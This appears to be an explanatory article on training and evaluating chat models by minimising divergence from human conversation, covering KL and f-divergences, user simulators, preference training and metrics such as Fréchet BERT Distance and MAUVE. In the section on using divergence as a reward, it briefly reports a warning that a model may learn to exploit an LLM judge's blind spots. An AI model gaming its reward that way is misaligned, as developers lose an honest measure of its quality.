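# Using divergence from human conversation as a training objective for chat models

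## What the method is and when it is used

A chat model takes the text of a conversation so far and produces the next message. One way to train it is to make its messages statistically hard to tell from those that people write in the same situation. Developers choose a set of human conversations, measure how much the model's replies differ from the human ones, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They measure this difference with a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Researchers use the method to build simulated users for testing and training assistants, and they also use parts of it to train the assistants themselves.

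Suppose someone sends "failed my driving test again" to a hundred friends, and forty reply "oh no, what happened?", thirty reply "ugh, sorry", fifteen make a joke, and the other fifteen each send something different. These proportions illustrate the *human reference distribution*, written P, which is the set of probabilities with which people in a chosen body of conversations give each possible reply to a given context. The *model distribution*, written Q, is the set of probabilities a model assigns to those replies. A typical assistant might put most of Q on a sympathetic paragraph followed by five tips for the next attempt, which hardly any of the friends would send.

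Training on a divergence moves Q towards P, which is a different aim from finding the one right answer. A model that always replied "oh no, what happened?" would give the most common human reply but still be far from P, because sixty of the hundred friends wrote something else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that even a single user could say many different things in the same context, and that the log records only the one the user typed.

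### The training steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps. For a conversation x and a reply y of T tokens,

Q(y | x) = Q(y₁ | x) × Q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The model writes a reply by repeatedly drawing one token and adding it to the text, so anyone who can run the model can compute Q for any reply. P can't be computed because it is known only through samples, usually a single human reply for each context.

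Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from a large model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with fragments of web-page text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

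*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training that raises the probability, token by token, of example replies that someone has supplied. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own replies, so nobody has to supply examples. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In *preference training*, the reward comes from human comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual data, in which annotators see a query and two candidate answers and choose the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model for such choices, gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that an annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these scores,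 then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The best-known early recipe, InstructGPT, combined all of this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the work described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts, and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

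### "Better" and "more like a person"

Divergence training teaches a chat model to reply more like a person would have, whereas preference training teaches it to give replies that raters judge better. Most arguments about the method concern this difference.

If seventy out of a hundred raters in the driving test example prefer the paragraph with five tips to "oh no, what happened?", the Bradley–Terry model scores the tips about 0.85 higher. Reinforcement learning on that score alone, with only these two replies to choose from, would push the model towards sending the tips every time, since any probability left on the question lowers the average reward. Minimizing a divergence from P would instead push the model to send the tips rarely, however much raters like them, because almost no friend sends five tips. The divergence also reaches zero when Q equals P, leaving nothing further to gain,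 while a reward model can keep giving higher scores to stranger and stranger text.

Lambert illustrates the drift with two Tülu 3 models' answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?". The model with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of prose. The model that also had preference training gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold headings and lists of applications and challenges. A person probably wouldn't type the second answer into a chat window, but raters tend to favour answers of that kind.

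The case for training on preferences is that resembling text is the wrong target for an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues argue that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Their results are consistent with this, since labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. A defender of imitation could fairly reply that this isn't a defeat for divergence training in general, because GPT-3 had learned to match web pages, most of which are neither conversations nor examples of someone helping.

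InstructGPT itself began with imitation. In the first of its three steps, the model learned to imitate contractors who wrote the kind of answer the developers wanted. The InstructGPT paper describes its target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers.

### A loss, a reward or a penalty

A divergence can enter training in three places.

Divergence from human conversation can be the loss itself, the quantity that training minimizes. Supervised fine-tuning on human replies already works this way. Lambert shows that the fine-tuning loss equals one particular divergence, the forward KL, plus a constant that depends only on the data, so lowering one lowers the other. Developers who fine-tune a model on logs of human chat are therefore training on divergence. The model generates no text during this process. The algorithm computes the probability the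 model gives each human reply and raises it.

Divergence can also be used as a reward. The model generates a reply, and a second model, the critic, estimates whether a person wrote it, given the context. Developers use a critic because P is available only through samples. The critic may be a *discriminator*, a classifier trained for this one job, or an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to do it. Wang and colleagues give a judge both the real user's reply and the generated one, and it rates from 1 to 7 which of them the human wrote. The score is only an estimate of closeness, and a fairly loose one when the critic is a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

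In the third role, the divergence is a penalty used alongside another reward, usually one from preference training. Developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model as a reference and penalize the model in training for moving away from it. According to Lambert, researchers first applied this *KL penalty* to dialogue agents, well before large language models became popular. The optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the score gap of 0.85 from the driving-test example multiplies the odds of the five tips by about 2.3. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 4,800, which leaves almost none of the original spread.

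In this third role, the reference is normally a model, not a set of human conversations. Keeping a chat model close to the reference therefore keeps it close to human conversation only as far as the reference was already close.

### Simulated users and assistants

A *user simulator* is a model that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers want one because real users are slow and expensive to recruit. A simulator is good only to the extent that it resembles real users, so writing clearer requests than they do makes it worse.

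Prompting an assistant to act as a user is common but works badly. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's turns in WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. They tested it by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 4 means as much uncertainty, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Given a short summary of the user's goal, UserLM-8b scored 4.33 on messages from users who were not in its training data. Llama3-8b-Instruct, an assistant of the same size, scored 21.40. The much smaller assistant Llama3.2-1b-Instruct scored 16.08, better than the larger one, in line with the paper's more general finding that better assistants make worse user simulators.

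A chat model's test score depends on which simulator plays the user. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on simulated coding and maths conversations when a prompted assistant played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The perplexity results are the better reason to believe the lower score, since the drop alone does not prove that UserLM-8b is realistic. A simulator that typed nonsense would also lower the score.

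Resembling human conversation is useful for an assistant only if it makes the assistant more helpful. People often ask an assistant for things the average person couldn't tell them, and human conversation also contains errors that nobody wants an assistant to copy. Results about simulators therefore cannot be applied to assistants, even when one experiment involves both.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a model prompted to role-play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is roughly chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark, the second assistant's advantage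 over the first was largest in creative writing and role play, and was not statistically significant in maths and coding.

This is good evidence that a humanlike simulator can produce a more helpful assistant, at least for an assistant with three billion parameters. But the assistant's reward came from judges who scored the quality of its responses, and nothing in the training rewarded it for sounding like a person.

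### Where the idea came from

The idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human goes back to Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and has to work out which is which. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that a restricted form of the test had already appeared in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery". Turing meant the game as a test, and more than sixty years passed before anyone had enough recorded conversation and large enough neural networks to train machines directly on likeness to humans.

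The chatbots of the mid-2010s used the simplest version of this method, which was to predict the next utterance. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained one network on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle model could hold a simple conversation but gave inconsistent answers. When asked for its job it answered "i'm a lawyer", and to "what do you do?" it answered "i'm a doctor". Vinyals and Le wrote in their abstract that they were optimising "the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information over many turns, and next-utterance prediction does not capture this purpose. Others complained that such models gave dull, generic replies. As a remedy, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, drew on the Turing test and rewarded a model for replies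 that a discriminator judged to be human.

All of these systems depended on whatever conversation was available in bulk. One source was Twitter, and *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018) attributes its appeal to the length limit, which encourages short and precise messages. Another was film subtitles. Subtitle files do not record who is speaking, so researchers treated every line as a new speaker's turn, although this was often wrong (*Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, 2018). A model that matched such data perfectly would sometimes answer a remark with the same character's next sentence.

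## Choosing the conversations to match and the divergence to minimise

A model with zero divergence from a set of conversations would reply exactly as the people in them do, including any oddities introduced by how the conversations were collected. The choice of conversations sets P, and therefore determines how a perfect model would behave. The choice of divergence only influences which of many imperfect models training arrives at, but it still matters because no real model fits P exactly.

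### Whose conversations, and which side of them

P can vary a lot depending on the source of the conversations. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) contains practice dialogues from websites for learners of English. Reddit threads and film subtitles are far larger sources, and *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) provides scripts that turn both into pairs of a context and a reply. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 paid crowdworkers and 21 language models.

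| Source | Who speaks to whom | Purpose | Human side | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Two imagined people, such as a shopper and a salesperson | Practising English | Both speakers | 13,118 dialogues |
| Reddit | Strangers, in front of other strangers | Discussing a post | Every commenter | 727 million pairs |
| Subtitles | Characters in films and television | Entertaining an audience | Both, but with no record of who speaks | 317 million pairs |
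| PRISM | Paid participants to a chatbot | Airing views and rating the answers | The user only | 8,011 conversations |

DailyDialog is tidier than real conversation. Li, Su and their co-authors corrected its spelling automatically and removed every dialogue with more than two speakers. In 18% of the dialogues, someone answers a question and then asks a new one, which keeps the conversation going. Annotators found an emotion in about 17% of the utterances, and of those roughly three quarters were happy and 6% angry. A model that matched this data perfectly would be polite and spell well, but it would be poor at simulating an irritated customer.

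How Reddit data is processed matters as much as who wrote it. By default, Henderson and colleagues discard any pair in which either text has fewer than 9 or more than 128 characters. A model with zero divergence from the remaining data would never write more than a sentence or two, whatever the question. Reddit also records only the people who chose to reply. Someone who doesn't know the answer can scroll past, so "I don't know" is probably rarer there than between two people talking, where silence is awkward. An advantage of Reddit threads is that several people may answer the same comment, which gives a developer more than one sample from P for that context.

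Subtitles are an imperfect record of conversation. Consecutive lines may come from different scenes, and Henderson and colleagues warn that they may not even come from the same show. Speaker labels are also missing. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* (2021) describes an attempt to fill them in with a classifier that guesses whether two lines belong to the same character, which was right about 77% of the time. Even with perfect labels, the lines would still be written by professional screenwriters for an audience, though the characters talk as if no one is watching.

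Vinyals and Le trained one chatbot on subtitles and another on helpdesk chats using nearly the same method, so comparing the two shows the effect of the data fairly directly. The helpdesk model asked which operating system the customer used and talked him through a fault in his remote connection. When someone pressed the subtitle model for a definition of morality, it replied "i don't have ethics", which would be a reasonable line in a film.

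In chatbot logs, a person writes the user's turns and a language model writes the replies. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on the user's turns, and also taught it to produce a special marker when the conversation is over, since users typically just leave. Training on the replies moves Q towards the model that wrote them, such as ChatGPT, which is not the same as moving it towards people. A developer who wants an assistant to match human replies needs conversations in which a person wrote the replies, such as the helpdesk chats.

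PRISM's conversations also reflect the study's instructions. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants had to continue after the first answer. A simulator that matched these conversations perfectly would presumably raise religion and politics more often than ordinary users do, and it would never end a conversation after a single answer.

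### The divergences

For a fixed context, P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of reply y under P and Q. The sums below run over all possible replies, and ln is the natural logarithm.

- Forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / Q(y)]
- Reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y) / P(y)]
- Total variation: TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|
- Jensen–Shannon: JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

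KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Forward KL averages over human replies, so it is large when the model gives low probability to replies that people do give. Reverse KL averages over the model's replies, so it is large when the model often generates replies that people rarely give. Either KL divergence can be infinite. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between replies to turn Q into P, so it never exceeds 1. Jensen–Shannon never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Swapping P and Q changes neither total variation nor Jensen–Shannon.

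Developers average the chosen divergence over all the contexts in the data set. Contexts that appear more often count for more, so the mix of conversations also affects the result.

All four belong to a family that Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, use to train language models. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Provided that P gives every reply some probability, the *f-divergence* is

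D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(y) f(Q(y) / P(y)).

The sum is forward KL when f(t) = −ln t and reverse KL when f(t) = t ln t. When Q equals P, every ratio is 1, so the sum is zero. If f is also strictly convex at 1, no other Q gives zero. A model that can represent P exactly therefore has the same best solution under all four divergences.

### Why predicting human replies minimises forward KL

Forward KL splits into two parts:

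KL(P‖Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y) − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y).

The first part is the *cross-entropy*. The second, H(P), is the *entropy* of the human data, which measures how varied people's replies are. H(P) doesn't depend on the model, so the fine-tuning loss and forward KL differ only by this constant.

Supervised fine-tuning estimates the cross-entropy by averaging −ln Q(y) over the human replies in a log, and minimizes that average. Statisticians call this *maximum likelihood*, because it makes the recorded replies as probable as possible under the model. The developer doesn't need to know P(y) for any reply.

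A perfect model's loss is the constant H(P), which is above zero whenever people vary in what they say. Nobody knows H(P) for real conversation, so a loss of 2.3 nats could mean that the model diverges widely from human conversation or that people are unpredictable.

Reverse KL has no such shortcut because it requires P(y) for replies the model has just generated, most of which don't appear in any log. *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (Popov and Kudinov, 2018) points out this difficulty and trains a discriminator to estimate the missing probabilities. Jensen–Shannon and total variation also depend directly on P(y), so they need some kind of estimate.

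### What happens when the model can't fit

Suppose someone texts "sorry, running late", and people answer "no worries" 60% of the time and "all good" 40%. A crude model that chooses each of the two words independently can match the frequency of every word, but it can't ensure that "worries" follows "no" and "good" follows "all".

Training this model on forward KL makes it copy the word frequencies. It then writes "no worries" 36% of the time, "all good" 16%, "no good" 24% and "all worries" 24%, so nearly half its replies are things nobody said. The forward KL is 0.67. Training can't remove these replies by dropping "all good", because forward KL becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people say.

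Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever sends "no good" or "all worries", which have zero probability under P. The model can avoid both only by sending the same reply every time. Always sending "no worries" gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, while always sending "all good" gives ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Minimising reverse KL therefore produces a model that always sends "no worries" and never sends "all good".

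Researchers call the first behaviour *mode-covering* and the second *mode-seeking*, a mode being a peak in the distribution. The usual illustration, as in *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), has a target with two peaks and a model that can form only one. Minimising forward KL then produces a wide peak that covers both, while minimising reverse KL produces a narrow peak on one of them. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a more exact version for a target that is a mixture of components that don't overlap. If the model can copy only one component, reverse KL is lowest when it copies the most common one. The reverse KL is then −ln of that component's share, which is where the 0.51 above comes from.

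Real language models choose each token based on all the earlier ones, so they don't have the crude model's handicap, but they have others, such as limited size and data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the spreading under forward KL is a general result for models of the standard kind. At a training optimum, the model's average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. The crude model fits this rule, since its entropy of 1.35 nats is the human entropy of 0.67 plus a forward KL of 0.67, allowing for rounding. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning, measured on the training data, so a fine-tuned model that can't match its human examples ends up too varied on average rather than overconfident.

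Minimising reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but not always. In a small artificial model, Zucchet and Linderman found that it raised entropy once the target became too complicated or too spread out to fit. In their experiments with large language models, they saw no such increase on average. They also show that when Q is close to P, the two KL divergences push the model in almost the same direction. The choice between them therefore matters most when Q is far from P.

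This seems to conflict with the complaint that early chatbots, which were trained by maximum likelihood, gave dull and generic replies. Much of that dullness probably came from how they generated text. Vinyals and Le's procedure took the most probable token at each step, so their chatbot's output showed none of Q's spread. *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in later models, always choosing likely tokens leads to repetition, while sampling tokens from Q tends to give incoherent text.

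Zhang and colleagues blame the incoherence on forward KL, which penalises gibberish only lightly. If a model otherwise matches people but puts 5% of its probability on gibberish that people never produce, its forward KL is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, while its reverse KL is infinite. The researchers therefore trained GPT-2 on a mixture of the usual loss and an approximate reverse cross-entropy. Human raters preferred this model's random samples to those of a model trained on the usual loss alone, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers restricted both models to their more probable tokens and tuned the cut-off carefully. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of training with a different divergence by sampling more carefully afterwards.

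### What each divergence rewards

Go and colleagues show that training on any f-divergence is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a reply y and receives the reward −f′(Q(y)/P(y)), where f′ is the slope of f. The table gives this reward for two replies, one that the model is a hundred times less likely to give than a human and one that it is a hundred times more likely to give. Each row includes an added constant that makes the reward zero when the two probabilities are equal. The constant doesn't change the average direction of training.

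| Divergence | f(t) | 100 times too rare | 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln t | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | t ln t | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon (doubled) | t ln[2t/(t+1)] + ln[2/(t+1)] | +3.9 | −0.68 |

Under forward KL, a reply that the model greatly underuses gets a very large reward, but the model seldom generates it, so training depends on rare, large updates. Reverse KL gives by far the heaviest penalty for overused replies. Total variation gives the same reward however large the error is, which makes it robust to outliers but noisy when the model is nearly right.

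Go and colleagues tested the four divergences on versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. One target was GPT-2's own distribution, reweighted towards text with positive sentiment. Training on reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores and the least variety. Across their tasks, forward KL tended to do the opposite and Jensen–Shannon came out in between, which is why they suggest Jensen–Shannon as a default. When the task was to include a particular word, the model trained on forward KL ended further from the target than the others, even as measured by forward KL. They suspect that noisy rewards are the cause. The model's limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because forward KL still lagged when the model could represent the target exactly.

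These targets were formulas that the researchers could evaluate for any text, up to a constant, but there is no such formula for human conversation. Supervised fine-tuning also draws its samples from people, so a human reply appears in the data as often as people give it, even if the model rarely generates it. Forward KL's poor results in these experiments are therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning on human dialogue.

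### A helpful model and an evasive one

Now suppose people answer some factual question helpfully 30% of the time, say "I don't know" 50% of the time and answer wrongly 20% of the time. These numbers are invented. Compare three models:

- Model A gives the three replies 30%, 50% and 20% of the time, exactly as people do.
- Model B answers helpfully 98% of the time and gives each of the other replies 1%.
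- Model C says "I don't know" 98% of the time and gives each of the other replies 1%.

Most people who asked the question would want model B. The forward KL for B is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.98) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = −0.355 + 1.956 + 0.599 = 2.20 nats,

and for C it is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = 1.020 − 0.336 + 0.599 = 1.28 nats.

By this measure the evasive model is closer to people than the helpful one. The fine-tuning loss puts them in the same order, at 3.23 for B and 2.31 for C, which is the forward KL plus the entropy of the human replies, 1.03. The other divergences agree:

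| Divergence from people | Model B (helpful) | Model C (evasive) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| Reverse KL | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Total variation | 0.68 | 0.48 |

No f-divergence ranks B as closer to human conversation than C. The two models have the same three probabilities in a different order, and C puts its 98% on the reply that people give more often. Each reply contributes P f(Q/P) to an f-divergence. Because f is convex, pairing the larger Q with the larger P never gives a bigger total than pairing them the other way round. Two divergences can rank models differently when the models aren't rearrangements of each other, as happened with "no worries".

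Model A has a divergence of zero, which is the goal of training. A developer who reached this goal would have a good simulation of the people in the data, but as an assistant it would be wrong a fifth of the time and helpful in only three cases out of ten.

According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), mode-seeking can be preferable when developers want to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others, which gives a reason to hope that reverse KL might do better. That works if the unwanted parts are rare. In this example, a model that could give only one reply would have a reverse KL of 1.20 for the helpful answer, 0.69 for "I don't know" and 1.61 for the wrong answer. Training would therefore lead it to say "I don't know", discarding the helpful answer along with the wrong one.

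### Narrowing P to a context, a speaker or an expert

The 30% rate of helpful answers in the example is an average over everybody, and most of those who say "I don't know" are presumably telling the truth. If a fifth of the people asked are experts, who answer helpfully 85% of the time, say "I don't know" 10% and are wrong 5%, then the corresponding figures for everyone else must be about 16%, 60% and 24% to give the same overall averages. Taking P from the experts alone reverses the ranking of the two models, which no change of divergence could do. The forward KL is now 0.19 for model B and 3.63 for model C, and the reverse KL is 0.10 for B and 2.18 for C. B is now closer to P under every f-divergence that distinguishes the two models, by the same argument that showed C was closer before.

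Developers can narrow P by giving the model more information about the situation, in training and in use. The simplest way is to include more of the conversation. Vinyals and Le trained their subtitle model to predict each sentence from the previous one alone. The model contradicted itself about its job, and some of that inconsistency was already in P. Film characters answer "what do you do?" with many different jobs, so even a model that matched P perfectly could give different answers if asked twice.

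Giving the model the user's goal also helps. With a summary of the goal, Naous and colleagues' UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat and 7.42 on PRISM, compared with 5.60 and 14.92 without it. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, including the messages that UserLM-8b had to predict. Supplying a goal is still fair, because a developer running a simulation chooses the user's goal in advance.

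Wang and colleagues go further and narrow P to one person. They set aside some of each user's earlier conversations, have a language model summarize the user's stable traits, and give both to the simulator. The target is that person's next message in PRISM, or their last comment in a thread on Reddit. With pooled data, it is unclear whose habits and values the model is learning. Kirk and colleagues record who said what for a related reason, to avoid generalizing from a "generic human".

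Individual detail makes a simulator more faithful, but it does not tend to make an assistant more helpful. A model that closely matches an evasive person will be evasive too. The useful condition for an assistant is that the speaker knows the subject and is trying to help, but the sources above seldom record this. Reddit identifies the author of a comment but not whether the author is right. PRISM has detailed profiles of its participants, but they are the ones asking the questions. Developers who want an expert P usually have to recruit experts or filter the replies, and their model will still copy the 5% of answers that the experts get wrong.

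## Measuring the distance from samples

The three-reply example specified P, so each divergence took one line of arithmetic. A log of real conversation usually holds only one human reply per context, so a developer can't compute the divergence for any single context.

The developer can, however, pool the contexts by comparing 5,000 human exchanges, each a context with its reply, with the same 5,000 contexts followed by the model's replies. Because the contexts are the same, the KL divergence between the human and model exchanges equals the average of the divergences in the separate contexts. Each reply has to stay attached to its context, because otherwise a model that consoled people who had passed their driving test and congratulated those who had failed could still match the overall mix of human replies.

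Even with pooling, long replies almost never repeat. Two samples of human replies would share few exact strings, so counting strings would give a large distance between them even though both came from people. An alternative is to fit a second language model to the human replies and use it in place of P. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that this is a bit circular, since building a text generator is often the same task as estimating P. A typical evaluation set of one to ten thousand sentences is also too small to train a good second model.

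### The probability of human replies

The simplest measure doesn't estimate P at all. The developer sets aside human replies that the model never trained on and computes how probable the model makes them. If these replies contain T tokens in total,

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln Q(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the replies. A four-token reply whose tokens have probabilities ½, ¼, ½ and ¼ has a probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into the same tokens.

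Like the fine-tuning loss, the average of −ln Q per reply estimates forward KL plus the unknown entropy of the human replies.

The calculation's main weakness is that it never uses anything the model writes. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token gets the same perplexity as one that samples from Q, although their conversations would be very different. Many systems use *nucleus sampling*, which at each step allows only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches, say, 0.95. If one human reply contains a token outside that set, the forward KL is infinite. Developers usually compute perplexity without the cut-off, so they score a slightly different model from the one people talk to.

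Some researchers reverse the calculation and measure the perplexity of the model's text under an outside model. This *generation perplexity* is easy to misread. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, strung together random picks from the ten most common four-token phrases in a set of Wikipedia articles. The result had a perplexity of 4.5 under GPT-2, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. They also found that GPT-2 models gave better scores to text from related models. The small GPT-2 gave its best score to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself, while OPT-2.7b, which is from a different model family, ranked text from the largest GPT-2 in the comparison first.

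### Fréchet BERT Distance

The other common measures start from *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists, so a developer can compare replies that share no exact wording.

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, join each context to its reply and embed the pair with BERT or RoBERTa, two models built to analyse text rather than write it. They then treat the human embeddings as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud described by its mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, and do the same for the model's embeddings, with μ_g and Σ_g. The Fréchet BERT Distance is

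FBD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖ + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The standard formula squares the first term, which the paper prints without the square. If an embedding were a single number, the second term would be (σ_r − σ_g)², the squared gap between the two standard deviations.

The distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ in other ways. For example, an embedding might have one number for tone, with half the human replies being jokes at +1 and half being condolences at −1. A model whose replies form a bell curve around 0 with the same variance would have a distance of zero, although many of its replies would be neither funny nor sympathetic.

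In Xiang and colleagues' own tests, the measure ranked chatbots much as human raters did. Across six sets of dialogues, the Spearman correlation between its rankings and the human ratings ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 with RoBERTa embeddings. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a reply shares with the recorded one, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.80.

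These results were weak evidence even in 2021, and they are now mostly of historical interest because the chatbots were far less capable than current ones. One of the perfect correlations came from a set with four systems, and a random ranking of four would match 1 time in 24. The sets held only 60 to 150 samples, while the covariance matrix for these models' 768-number embeddings has about 295,000 separate entries to estimate.

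The correlation also depended heavily on the embedding model. With BERT, it fell to 0.43 on one set and 0.40 on another. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because RoBERTa's embeddings are closer to Gaussian. But on the first of those sets, the two models scored nearly the same on their normality test (0.68 and 0.65), so this is probably not the full explanation.

### MAUVE

MAUVE drops the Gaussian assumption and groups the embeddings into clusters instead. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compute it as follows:

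1. Collect human texts and model texts (5,000 of each in their experiments).
2. Embed every text with an outside language model, by default GPT-2 Large.
3. Pool the embeddings and sort them into k clusters of nearby texts, with k = 500.
4. Count the share of human texts and of model texts in each cluster. These shares stand in for P and Q.
5. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plot the point (e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)), e^(−c·KL(P‖R))), with c = 5.
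6. Take the area under the resulting curve.

The mixture R keeps the divergences finite because it gives some probability to everything that people or the model produce. The first coordinate falls when the model produces things people rarely say, and the second falls when it leaves out things people do say. If P and Q are identical, every point is (1, 1) and the score is 1.

For one point of the curve, take people and the evasive model, model C, and suppose each of the three replies forms its own cluster. P is (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) and Q is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), so at λ = 0.5 the mixture R is (0.155, 0.74, 0.105). Then

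KL(P‖R) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.155) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.74) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.105) = 0.131,

and the same calculation for Q gives KL(Q‖R) = 0.224. The point is (e^(−1.12), e^(−0.66)), or about (0.33, 0.52). The helpful model's point at λ = 0.5 is (0.16, 0.30). Over the whole curve, the evasive model scores about 0.39 and the helpful one roughly 0.15. MAUVE had to rank them this way, since each coordinate depends on an f-divergence between P and Q, and every f-divergence puts the evasive model closer to people.

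Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web text by four sizes of GPT-2, using two sampling methods. They asked 214 crowdworkers which of two continuations was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. MAUVE's Spearman correlations with the resulting rankings were 0.95, 0.81 and 0.86, compared with 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74 for generation perplexity.

MAUVE's lead later shrank in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which changed the estimator slightly and reported the worst correlation within one standard deviation of random variation. MAUVE's correlations became 0.86, 0.71 and 0.76. Its lead over generation perplexity on human-likeness was 0.05, and with eight systems a gap that size can come from as few as two swaps of neighbours in the ranking. Both papers also use text from a 2019 model, none of it conversation, so they provide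 little evidence about how MAUVE would rank current chat models.

### What the clusters capture

Replacing texts with clusters discards information. Pimentel and colleagues show that the KL divergence over texts equals the KL divergence over clusters plus the average divergence within clusters. MAUVE uses only the divergence over clusters. The helpful and wrong answers in the example could easily fall into one cluster if they differed only in a date. In that case, a model that said "I don't know" half the time, answered wrongly 40% of the time and helpfully 10% would get a perfect score.

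This loss doesn't seem to hurt agreement with human raters. When Pimentel and colleagues computed older divergences on the same clusters, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon agreed with the ratings slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. They concluded that MAUVE works well because of the clusters rather than its new divergence.

They then altered human articles to find out what the clusters capture. Shuffling words or swapping the first halves of articles raised the divergence, so the clusters reflect word order and some coherence. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the divergence, and the altered text still scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output. This insensitivity is a problem for training a user simulator, which should imitate how people drop words when they type.

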